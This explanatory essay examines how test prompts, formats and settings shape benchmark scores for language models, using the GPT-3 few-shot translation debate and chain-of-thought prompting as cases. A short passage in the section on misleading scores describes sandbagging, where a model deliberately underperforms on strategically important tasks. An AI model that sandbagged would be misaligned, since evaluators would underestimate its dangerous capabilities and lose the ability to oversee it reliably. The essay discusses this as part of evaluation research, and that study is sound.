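# How a developer's choice of test prompts and settings shapes early views of an AI model

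## What a launch score measures

A language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. When a company releases a new model, it also publishes scores, mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For the first days or weeks, outsiders have little else to judge the model by. The company, or an official tester working with it, chose the prompts, tools and computing budget used to produce those scores.

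Such choices can change a score greatly. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on the same 1,400 questions from seven benchmarks, using several prompt layouts. Phi-4 scored 0.7% when told to answer in JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs, and over 75% when told to put its answer between two marker lines.

The marking program found a readable answer in only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to the JSON prompt and counted the rest as wrong, although the model had not become worse at the questions. Phi-4 opened 85% of the replies with a stray formatting mark. Mehta also cut every reply off at 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left little room for anything except the answer.

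### The settings behind a score

The simplest prompt, called zero-shot, contains only the task. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the task. These examples may teach the model something about the task, or may only show it what an answer should look like. The debate over the translation scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was about which of these the examples had done. A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Reasoning models write one without being asked, and testers can often limit its length.

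For tasks that take more than a single question and answer, the tester needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns the results, stores notes and gives the model another turn. The tester also sets a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on one task, and decides how many attempts to allow.

Elicitation means everything a tester does to get a model to show an ability, short of building a new model. It sometimes includes light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training. A published result's elicitation framing consists of the settings used to produce it and the description of the model that those settings suggest to a reader.

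Developers describe their settings, often in little detail, in launch posts and in system cards, the reports on abilities, risks and safety tests that they publish with a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tabulates the limits that such documents disclosed for runs on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The columns for token, turn and time limits are mostly empty. However, the research group Epoch AI, which reported its own run of Google's Gemini 3, stated a limit of one million tokens and 30 seconds per tool call.

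Academic papers often omit test settings too. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models, and 2% of abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Disclosing this would take only a few lines. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) lists the exact model identifiers, the reasoning effort (high), the output budget (24,000 tokens) and the query dates in three short paragraphs of an appendix.

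### Score, capability and gap

Let S(m, t, e) be the expected score of model m on tasks of kind t under elicitation e, averaged over draws of questions and over the randomness in the model's replies. A developer picks one elicitation, e₀, and publishes an estimate of S(m, t, e₀) based on a limited number of questions.

Most readers want to know what the model can do, which is a different quantity. Fix a set E of permitted methods. The model's capability within E is the best expected score that any of those methods achieves:

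C(m, t, E) = max S(m, t, e), over all e in E

The elicitation gap is the distance between that and the developer's figure:

G = C(m, t, E) − S(m, t, e₀)

If e₀ belongs to E, the gap is zero when the developer found the best permitted method and positive otherwise. Testing that leaves a large gap is under-elicitation.

The gap can't be calculated until someone specifies what E contains. Suppose Microsoft had launched Phi-4 with the JSON score. The gap would be zero if E held only that prompt, and about 75 points if it held all five of Mehta's layouts. Adding solved examples, a calculator, longer replies or a vote over a hundred attempts to E can't lower the capability, because the maximum over a larger set is never smaller. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, treats even the rule for picking the best of several attempts as part of the elicitation. It also describes the usual practice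 as fixing one amount of computation and reporting the score there, which gives a single point on what could be a capability curve, a plot of score against computation.

The choice of E depends on whose efforts the test is meant to represent. For tests of dangerous abilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes an amount of effort "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". It also acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve the score, and leaves open how much effort is enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers whether the testers are at least as skilled and numerous as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably are if the worry is lone terrorists, but they are not if it is the whole open-source community. A firm choosing a coding assistant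 would define E differently, perhaps as whatever its own engineers would try in a week.

The definition works less well for fine-tuning, because a model trained on enough examples of a task may learn it, whether or not it could do the task before. Redwood Research gives the example of harmful behaviour that appears only when the date 2024 is in the prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that from direct training, so success afterwards would be no evidence of what the model could do before.

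In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate the two by what a model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a behaviour when it makes a rare one common, and creates a behaviour when it adds one that was previously out of reach. This is sensible, but it leaves open which budget to use, as Li and Liu more or less accept when they make reach relative to a compute budget. An answer that turns up once in a thousand samples is out of reach for a tester who draws ten but well within reach for one who draws ten thousand.

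Before any training, a model with a latent ability and a model without that ability can have the same zero-shot score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference in bits. They go through the training examples in order and add up how much worse the model predicts each answer, just before learning from it, than the fully trained model predicts answers to unseen examples. The sum measures how much usable information the training put into the model. A latent ability may need very little data to bring out, whereas an absent one requires more information from training. The paper develops the measure through theorems and toy models, and refers to a companion paper for the empirical work.

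In practice, an evaluator has to set a limit, such as "any prompt and these tools, no fine-tuning" or "fine-tuning on up to 500 examples", and publish it with the score.

### What success and failure show

Every permitted elicitation gives a score at or below C. If one prompt reliably gets a model to do something, the model has that ability, even if many other prompts fail. A failure shows only that the attempt did not bring the ability out.

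*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the probability p that a model solves a question in one attempt, from capability, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, the second probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 128 independent attempts include at least one success 72% of the time.

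If all 128 fail, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for p at about 3/128, or 2.3%. That upper bound is valid for S at the one setting tested, but not for other prompts. Collecting more data under a bad prompt only makes the measurement for that prompt more precise. Mehta collected 7,000 replies from Phi-4 under the JSON prompt, enough to measure the 0.7% very precisely, but that figure was still too low by a factor of a hundred as an estimate of what Phi-4 could do.

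A test run gives only a lower bound on what a model can score. This is most awkward in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, because there the reassuring result is a failure. For this purpose, Redwood Research defines a capability as an upper bound on the score a model will reach in a given deployment. To infer that upper bound from test runs, the tester must also argue that the elicitation (the methods used to draw out the model's ability) was at least as strong as anything the model will meet in use.

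### The best of many prompts

Success can mislead too, when a tester tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score.

If a model's true accuracy on a 100-question benchmark is 50% under every prompt, one run has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so 45% and 55% are both ordinary results. If a tester runs 20 prompts and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed the true accuracy, on average, by 5 points times the expected largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. A University of Washington table gives that multiplier as 1.03 for four draws and 1.70 for fourteen; for twenty it is about 1.87. The expected best score is then 50 + 5 × 1.87, or about 59%. The tester would credit the best prompt with a gain of nine points, although the choice of prompt has no effect on the model's accuracy.

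Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The tester can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. If the tester picks the winner on the first 100 questions and then runs that prompt alone on 100 fresh ones, the luck does not carry over and the expected score is 50% again. If only 100 questions exist, the tester can split them in half, but the final score will then have a standard error of 7 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that the model does not learn the answers while the tester tries out prompts, because its parameters never change. The held-out questions are still needed because the choice of prompt depended on the first set.

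This error occurs in real tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports how eight reasoning models did on the US law-school admission test under three prompts. On a 77-question test, one small model, a distilled version of Llama 8B, scored 53%, 60% and 70%, a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. On 1,037 other questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63% with the same prompts. Anyone who saw only the 77-question results would have credited the third prompt with an effect that was mostly noise.

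Independent errors inflate the winning score the most. Prompts usually share some of their error, because a hard batch of questions tends to be hard under any wording. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split each candidate's error into a part common to all candidates and a part of its own. Only the second part inflates the winning score. If the two parts had equal variance, the nine points in the example would shrink to between six and seven.

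Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each time, the software kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the current one. With 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some rewrites were better than others, so part of a winner's lead could be real, but with 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of its measured lead over the average candidate remained on the held-out questions.

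Leaderboards pick winners among models in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflated the tied leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

The asymmetry still holds. A prompt that does well on fresh questions shows that the model has the ability, and a single correct solution to a problem too hard to guess is evidence at any sample size. But an estimate of the elicitation gap can be too small if the search missed the best method, or too large if the tester searched and scored on the same questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to estimate how well the whole procedure, including the search, performs on fresh data at a stated search budget.

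### Other reasons for a misleading score

Testers can fix an accidentally poor prompt by writing a better one, but that may not fix sandbagging, in which the model or whoever prepared it deliberately makes it underperform. Redwood Research worries in particular about a model that sandbags on only a few strategically important tasks, because general training to be helpful might not affect its performance on them. As a remedy, it discusses fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself.

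A refusal is usually visible in the reply. A model that declines to explain a cyberattack may still be able to, so a tester who counts the refusal as a wrong answer confuses willingness with ability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* records refusals separately from unreadable or truncated answers for this reason. The method used to detect refusals can also change the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a language model as judge and found that a simpler keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

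Memorised answers, or contamination, raise the score. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be recalling the answers, so correct ones aren't reliable evidence of ability. The surest protection is a test newer than the model's training data. Ku's 77-question paper dates from April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ends.

Changing the prompts or settings can't fix a badly built benchmark, such as one whose answer key is wrong or whose answer options give away the correct one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats test administration as a separate problem from contamination and construction. Even a clean, well-made benchmark can yield different scores depending on how people administer it.

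### How far format moves scores

The most-quoted figures, which *EvalSafetyGap* repeats, are old. Changing the prompt format moved a Llama 2 model's score by up to 76 points and GPT-3.5's by up to 56, though GPT-3.5's median spread across 53 tasks was only 6.4 points. More recent measurements also show very large differences in extreme cases and modest ones in typical cases.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The scores of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 points, and the choice of character could put any of the three in first place. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@" sign. Its average over all 30 was 69%, with a standard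 deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an outlier and most characters lowered the score far less.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the marking. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, then marked the replies twice, once with conventional automatic rules and once with a language model that judged the meaning. On a set of school science questions, switching to the language model cut the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's score across templates from 28 points to half a point. The ranking of four open models, which had changed considerably between templates, became nearly stable. Phi-4's unreadable JSON fits this explanation. But marking probably doesn't account for all of the sensitivity, since Mehta found that some layouts raised accuracy even where nearly all the replies were readable.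 And when human annotators marked a sample for Hua and colleagues, the verdict on a question was the same under all 12 templates only 73% of the time.

Larger changes of format still matter for recent models. Gringras asked the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without the options, models scored 20 points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 5 points better on a test of social bias and 9 points worse on MMLU. The two versions also needed different marking methods, so the differences can't be attributed to the question format alone. A developer could still pick the version that makes its model look better without changing the questions.

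In some comparisons, larger models' scores seem less sensitive to the test setup. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored a family of small models on a coding benchmark with a different marker around the code. One of the smallest models gained as much as 6 points, but the gain shrank with size, and the largest model scored lower. In Mehta's data, the average swing was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B, the biggest of the four models tested. But Su and colleagues found that Llama models were no less sensitive at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

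Prompt wording may no longer matter much for reasoning models on questions of this kind. On Ku's 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with a bare request, 98.6% with an elaborate expert persona and 98.6% with an order to reply with one letter. Scores so close to 100% have little room to vary, but the two weakest models, at around 57% and 63%, also showed no significant difference between prompts. Switching off the thinking phase, which the software supported only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

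## GPT-3 and the claim that it learns from examples

Until 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it on thousands of solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a handful of solved examples in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. With examples in the prompt, it sometimes matched models fine-tuned for the task.

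The GPT-3 paper's title describes the model as learning a task from a few examples. Critics later accepted the high scores GPT-3 got with examples but disputed some of the low scores it got without them. They therefore also disputed the idea that the examples had taught it the task.

### OpenAI's tests

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings: zero-shot (no solved examples), one-shot (one example) and few-shot (as many examples as would fit into the model's 2,048-token limit, usually 10 to 100). They drew the examples at random from the benchmark's training questions. Where a benchmark had separate development questions, they used these to choose the number of examples before running the test questions. This guards against inflating the score by picking the number that happens to do best on the test.

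On most tasks the score rose with the number of examples, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions, general knowledge | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
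| Winograd, what a pronoun refers to | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and averaged the results over 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with size in every setting, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at "in-context learning", their term for picking up a task from the prompt alone. They warned readers not to treat the average as a rigorous benchmark.

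On a few tasks, examples hardly helped. The word-in-context task asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on it with 32 examples, and guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success. On ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored 37%, 34% and 40% in the three rounds, and guessing gives 33%. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, possibly because it reads only from left to right.

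Scores in the appendix suggest that something else was wrong with the word-in-context test. Without examples, all seven smaller models scored 0.00%. A model that guessed, or always answered yes, would have got about half the questions right, so the zeros almost certainly came from the prompt or the marking.

The paper qualifies the claim in its title, but a reader who knew only the title and the chart of averages would have missed this. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues explain that they use "few-shot" without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task or recognises one from its training. In the limitations section, they describe a spectrum between the two. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words on the spot but must have learned to translate during training.

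### Two changes at once

Translation was among the tasks where examples raised GPT-3's scores the most. OpenAI measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine's translation also appear in a human translation of the same text. BLEU lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short. From French to English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64.

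Those prompts differed in format as well as in the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt was the question "What is the English translation of" followed by the French sentence, while the prompts with examples consisted only of pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign. The rise from 21.2 to 39.2 therefore measures the combined effect of the examples and the change of format. LAMBADA had the same problem, since only the prompts with examples used a fill-in-the-blank layout.

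The scores of the smaller models suggest that the question format was unreliable. Translating from Romanian to English without examples, the model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 16.3, the 6.7-billion model 8.3, the 13-billion model 20.2 and the full GPT-3 19.9. With one example, the same four models scored 30.6, 33.2, 35.6 and 38.6. The zero-shot Romanian scores do not rise smoothly with size, although Brown and colleagues describe the improvement as smooth in all three settings. The 6.7-billion model probably scored half as much as a model less than half its size because the question often failed to produce a translation, not because it was that much worse at translating Romanian.

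### Reynolds and McDonell's retest

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tested this directly on French-to-English translation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They used Babbage and Curie, two models that OpenAI offered through its API, a service that lets outsiders send prompts to a model running on the company's computers. OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, but Reynolds and McDonell took them to be the 6.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models from the GPT-3 paper.

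They reran OpenAI's prompts and added two of their own:

| Prompt | What the model received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, no examples | Q: What is the English translation of [French sentence] A: |
| OpenAI, with examples | [French sentence] = [English sentence], repeated, and finally [French sentence] = |
| Simple colon | French: [French sentence], and on the next line English: |
| Master translator | A French phrase is provided: [French sentence], and on the next line "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:" |

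The BLEU scores were:

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published result | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published result | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published result | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
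| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt using two language names and two colons scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format and 22.4 for OpenAI's published zero-shot result. The cleanest comparison is with the rerun of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, which used the same engine and access route and scored 18.7. Rewording alone raised that score by 14.6 points.

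Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised Curie's score only from 33.3 to 33.4, and adding one cut it to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and concluded that a single example could mislead the model, because Curie had continued the text as if the example and the new sentence belonged to one story.

The outputs also explained the poor zero-shot results. When OpenAI's question failed, the model often wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores like the blank in a school exercise, instead of a translation. Such replies share almost no word sequences with the English reference, so they lower the BLEU score without showing how well the model translates. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without such failures, but they did not count them. If the two prompts produce equally good translations whenever the model translates at all, and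 every other reply earns nothing, then about 1 − 18.7/33.3, or 44%, of the replies to OpenAI's question failed. This is only approximate because BLEU is not a simple average over sentences.

From this they argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt often serve to locate a task the model already knows. Translating French takes a vocabulary of thousands of words and a grammar, and a few sentence pairs can't supply either. According to OpenAI's paper, its 64 examples amount to a page or two of text. The knowledge must already be in the parameters, and the prompt only has to make clear that a translation should come next. If so, another prompt that makes this clear should work about as well as examples, and on Curie the two labels did.

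### What the retest settled

The evidence is narrow because Reynolds and McDonell measured only translation, in one direction, which they attributed to limited time and money. They reported that most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially those for question answering, could easily be improved in the same way, but gave no figures. They also left GPT-3's largest engine, Davinci, out of the translation table, though they used it elsewhere in the paper.

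Their rerun also scored well below OpenAI's published results. With one example and OpenAI's own format, Curie scored 24.1, compared with the published 31.4, and Babbage scored 21.8, compared with 31.6. They suggested that the API had changed since OpenAI's tests or that they didn't know some of the settings. One difference may be how the text was generated. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Early users of the API did not mention beam search among the options they described.

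The inferred model sizes are another weak point. If Curie had fewer than 13 billion parameters, a lower score would be unsurprising and the bare prompt's 33.3 would be more impressive. If it was the 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, the published zero-shot score to compare it with would be 15.5, not 22.4.

None of their prompts beat OpenAI's 38.3 with 64 examples. The API's limits prevented them from testing 64 examples themselves, so they used ten. If their rerun had fallen about 7 points short with 64 examples, as it did with one, it would have scored about 31, slightly below the bare prompt. But that is a guess, and 64 examples may have an effect that ten don't. On Babbage, even ten examples in OpenAI's format beat the bare prompt, 25.1 to 23.5, but the master-translator prompt beat both with 26.5.

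The retest showed that the published zero-shot baseline was too low. If Curie was the 13-billion-parameter model, the score of 22.4 understated its ability to translate without examples by about 11 points. The retest did not show that OpenAI had underestimated GPT-3's best translation performance, because the published 64-example score was higher than any Reynolds and McDonell obtained. The elicitation gap is therefore large if only prompts without examples are allowed, but if 64 examples are also allowed, OpenAI had already found the best prompt in the table. The mistake was to attribute the whole difference between the two published scores to learning from the examples.

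### What other early users found

Hobbyists had been finding better prompts since the summer of 2020. In July, Arram Sabeti ran four slightly different story prompts five times each and got stories of very different quality (*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, 2020). Sabeti advised treating a failure as evidence about the prompt, not about GPT-3. The essayist Gwern, who had access to the API from June, made the same point: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Other users repeated the line, including a commenter who quoted it on 18 July in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter.

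Arithmetic provided some of the best evidence. OpenAI had written its sums without commas, and GPT-3's few-shot accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit addition to about 25% on four digits and 10% on five. As Gwern explains, GPT-3 received text in chunks of varying length, so a number such as 70710 could arrive as one chunk or be split in several ways. Commas break long numbers into short groups that appeared far more often in its training data. A user named Matt Brockman tested thousands of sums and found that commas improved accuracy several-fold and that dollar signs improved it further. Putting spaces between the letters of an anagram seemed to help for the same reason.

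GPT-3 often answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, which critics could take as proof that it understood nothing. Gwern reports that GPT-3 could reject such questions if the prompt included an instruction not to answer nonsense. In ordinary text, an answer usually follows a question, so a model trained to continue text is unlikely to object unless the prompt makes objecting a normal reply. A fair test of that instruction should also count the sensible questions that GPT-3 rejected by mistake.

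Gwern also reports that better prompts raised the word-in-context score from chance to over 70%. This is a striking reversal, because OpenAI had tried several phrasings and offered an explanation for the chance-level score based on GPT-3's architecture. Some of the gain could be luck from picking the best of many prompts, but probably not all 20 points.

Most of the other hobbyist evidence consists of selected outputs. Gwern kept roughly one poem in every three to five, which shows that GPT-3 could write such poems but is weak evidence of how often it would. Some failures also persisted with every prompt people tried. Many users tried to get GPT-3 to rhyme reliably, partly to prove Gwern wrong about the cause, and none succeeded. Gwern's explanation is that the chunks hide how words are spelled and pronounced. If so, GPT-3 lacked the knowledge it needed to rhyme reliably, and no prompt could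 bring it out.

These users did not all share Reynolds and McDonell's view of what examples do. Gwern thought OpenAI's scores were too low but agreed that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from its prompt. However, Gwern also found that examples had no effect on one task, parity, which asks whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability no matter how many solved examples the prompt contained.

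### Learning a task or locating it

Researchers soon gave the idea of locating a task a mathematical form. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which reviews this work, traces it to a 2021 account of few-shot prompting as Bayesian inference. The prompt is evidence about which task the text belongs to, and the model's reply averages over the possibilities. In simplified form:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(reply | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over tasks

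If the only plausible tasks for the French sentence are translating it and continuing it in French, P(translate | prompt) might be 0.56 with OpenAI's question, in line with the rough estimate above. Either two labels or ten examples could raise it close to 1 without changing the other factor, which determines how good the translation is once the model is translating. On this account, examples teach the model something only if they improve that factor or lead the model to a task that was not in its training.

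OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-3 learns from examples was the word puzzles, since the model could hardly do them without examples and was unlikely to have seen them in training. But Brown and colleagues used the same instruction for all five puzzles, a request to unscramble the letters into a word. This described the symbol-removal puzzle poorly, because its letters are already in the right order and the model only has to delete the punctuation and spaces between them. The examples therefore showed what the task was, which the instruction had not done. That may explain some of the rise from 8% to 67%, but probably not all of it, because a single example should make the task fairly clear, and the score still rose by more than 20 points between one example and a hundred.

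*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task from learning it by experiment. A model recognises a task if it can identify it from the questions and the kinds of answers, without using which answer goes with which question. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. To test learning, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced the answers with characters that have no obvious meaning, so the model had to work out from the pairs which character went with which kind of review. Recognition appeared even in small models and improved little with size or more examples, while learning improved markedly with both. OpenAI's Davinci was one of the large models tested.

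Other studies support each half of this. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, cites language tasks where examples help even when their answers are wrong, as would be expected if the examples mainly convey what kind of task it is. It also cites experiments where models infer mathematical functions they have not seen before. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that on some datasets, including one on world capitals, models recognised the task even when none of the examples resembled the test question.

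Reynolds and McDonell were therefore probably right about translation, and by saying that GPT-3 is "often" not learning, they allow for tasks on which it does. The harder question is whether learning a task is always different from locating one. If a model has learned to combine simple operations in endless ways, finding the right combination from examples could be called either. The robot survey places combining familiar rules between choosing a familiar task and inferring a new one. *Beyond Prediction* narrows the question further by checking that the examples single out one task, breaking that task's definition into components, and testing which ones a model recovers.

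If examples only help the model identify a task it has already learned, better wording can replace them. But if they teach the task, the few-shot score depends partly on information the tester supplied, and a user without examples can't count on the same result.

### Why the first picture lasted

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API, so outsiders couldn't download the model. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) noted that this raised questions about access and about whether researchers could replicate results. Reynolds and McDonell got access from OpenAI, which they thanked in their paper, but they could neither confirm the size of the engines nor rerun the 64-example test.

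Many people without API access used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on GPT-3, as a substitute. It was a poor substitute because, according to Gwern, its makers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, and the game shortened replies, blocked certain words and changed without notice. The first reply to a custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failed questions on GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. Because Marcus and Davis had picked out failures, retrying the questions in AI Dungeon would probably have produced some correct answers too, so the game's settings probably don't explain the whole difference.

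Players of the game also lacked a setting, available to API users, that generated several replies and kept the one the model rated most probable. In the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, one participant explained that some widely shared errors came from settings that made GPT-3 give the same wrong reply every time, and that ranking several replies would have produced the right one. Another asked how to rank replies and guessed that it required the API, which most participants didn't have.

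OpenAI's results, by contrast, were easy to reprint. In March 2021, a month after Reynolds and McDonell's paper, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced the chart of averages over 42 benchmarks and repeated that accuracy rose faster with examples than without. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the same three settings and the same finding, in a passage that also cites research from 2022. Both report OpenAI's results correctly, but a reader who learned about GPT-3 from them would have had no reason to question the zero-shot prompts.

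Testers copied the format as well as the numbers. A fixed layout with a set number of examples lets them compare models and saves them from writing a new prompt for every benchmark. Gwern conceded that researchers had no time to repair the prompts for dozens of benchmarks by hand. But a fixed prompt can carry the same fault into every comparison. Few-shot layouts remained in use long after GPT-3, and the 2025 experiments with separator characters used one on the exam benchmark MMLU. In 2020, GPT-3 had done little better than guessing on some parts of MMLU. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this was partly because the format required the model to give its answer in the first token of its reply.

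## Answer-only prompts and step-by-step reasoning

Reynolds and McDonell's suspicion about MMLU applies to any question that takes several steps to solve. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Gopher, the DeepMind model described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), has 80 layers, and each token passes through all of them once. If the first token must be the answer, Gopher has to solve the whole problem within 80 layers. If it can write an intermediate result first, it can use that result as input and has another 80 layers for the next step.

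Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model must work out how many apples the cafeteria has now. Both prompts start with the same solved example, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In shortened form:

| | Answer only | Step by step |
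|---|---|---|
| Solution in the example | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Model's reply about the apples | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 |

With the first prompt, the model has to subtract 20, keep track of the 3 internally and add 6 before it writes anything. With the second, the 3 is already in the text, so the model only has to add 6.

The extra tokens don't help by themselves. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with answer-only examples, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with written steps. Dots record no intermediate results for the model to build on. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either (6.1%), so the benefit probably didn't come from the extra information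 in the examples.

### The picture in 2021 and 2022

Rae and colleagues compared Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with smaller models of up to 7.1 billion parameters trained on the same data. Across 152 tasks, size helped greatly with medicine, science and the humanities, but much less with mathematics, logic and common sense. On high-school mathematics, Gopher scored lower than a smaller model. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems, and suggested that this might be a limitation of the large language model approach.

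Gopher did not write out a solution to any of these problems. Twenty of the tasks measured how well it predicted text. For the other 132, Rae and colleagues gave it a question with a list of possible answers and counted the one to which it assigned the highest probability as its choice. This method avoids unreadable replies, but it doesn't let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

OpenAI published an even more discouraging estimate for school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student could solve all of them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 of the problems and tested them on the rest. In what they called a naive extrapolation of the trend across model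 sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80%.

Answer-only testing can't explain that estimate, because these models wrote out full solutions and had a calculator. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the answer instead of a full solution, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

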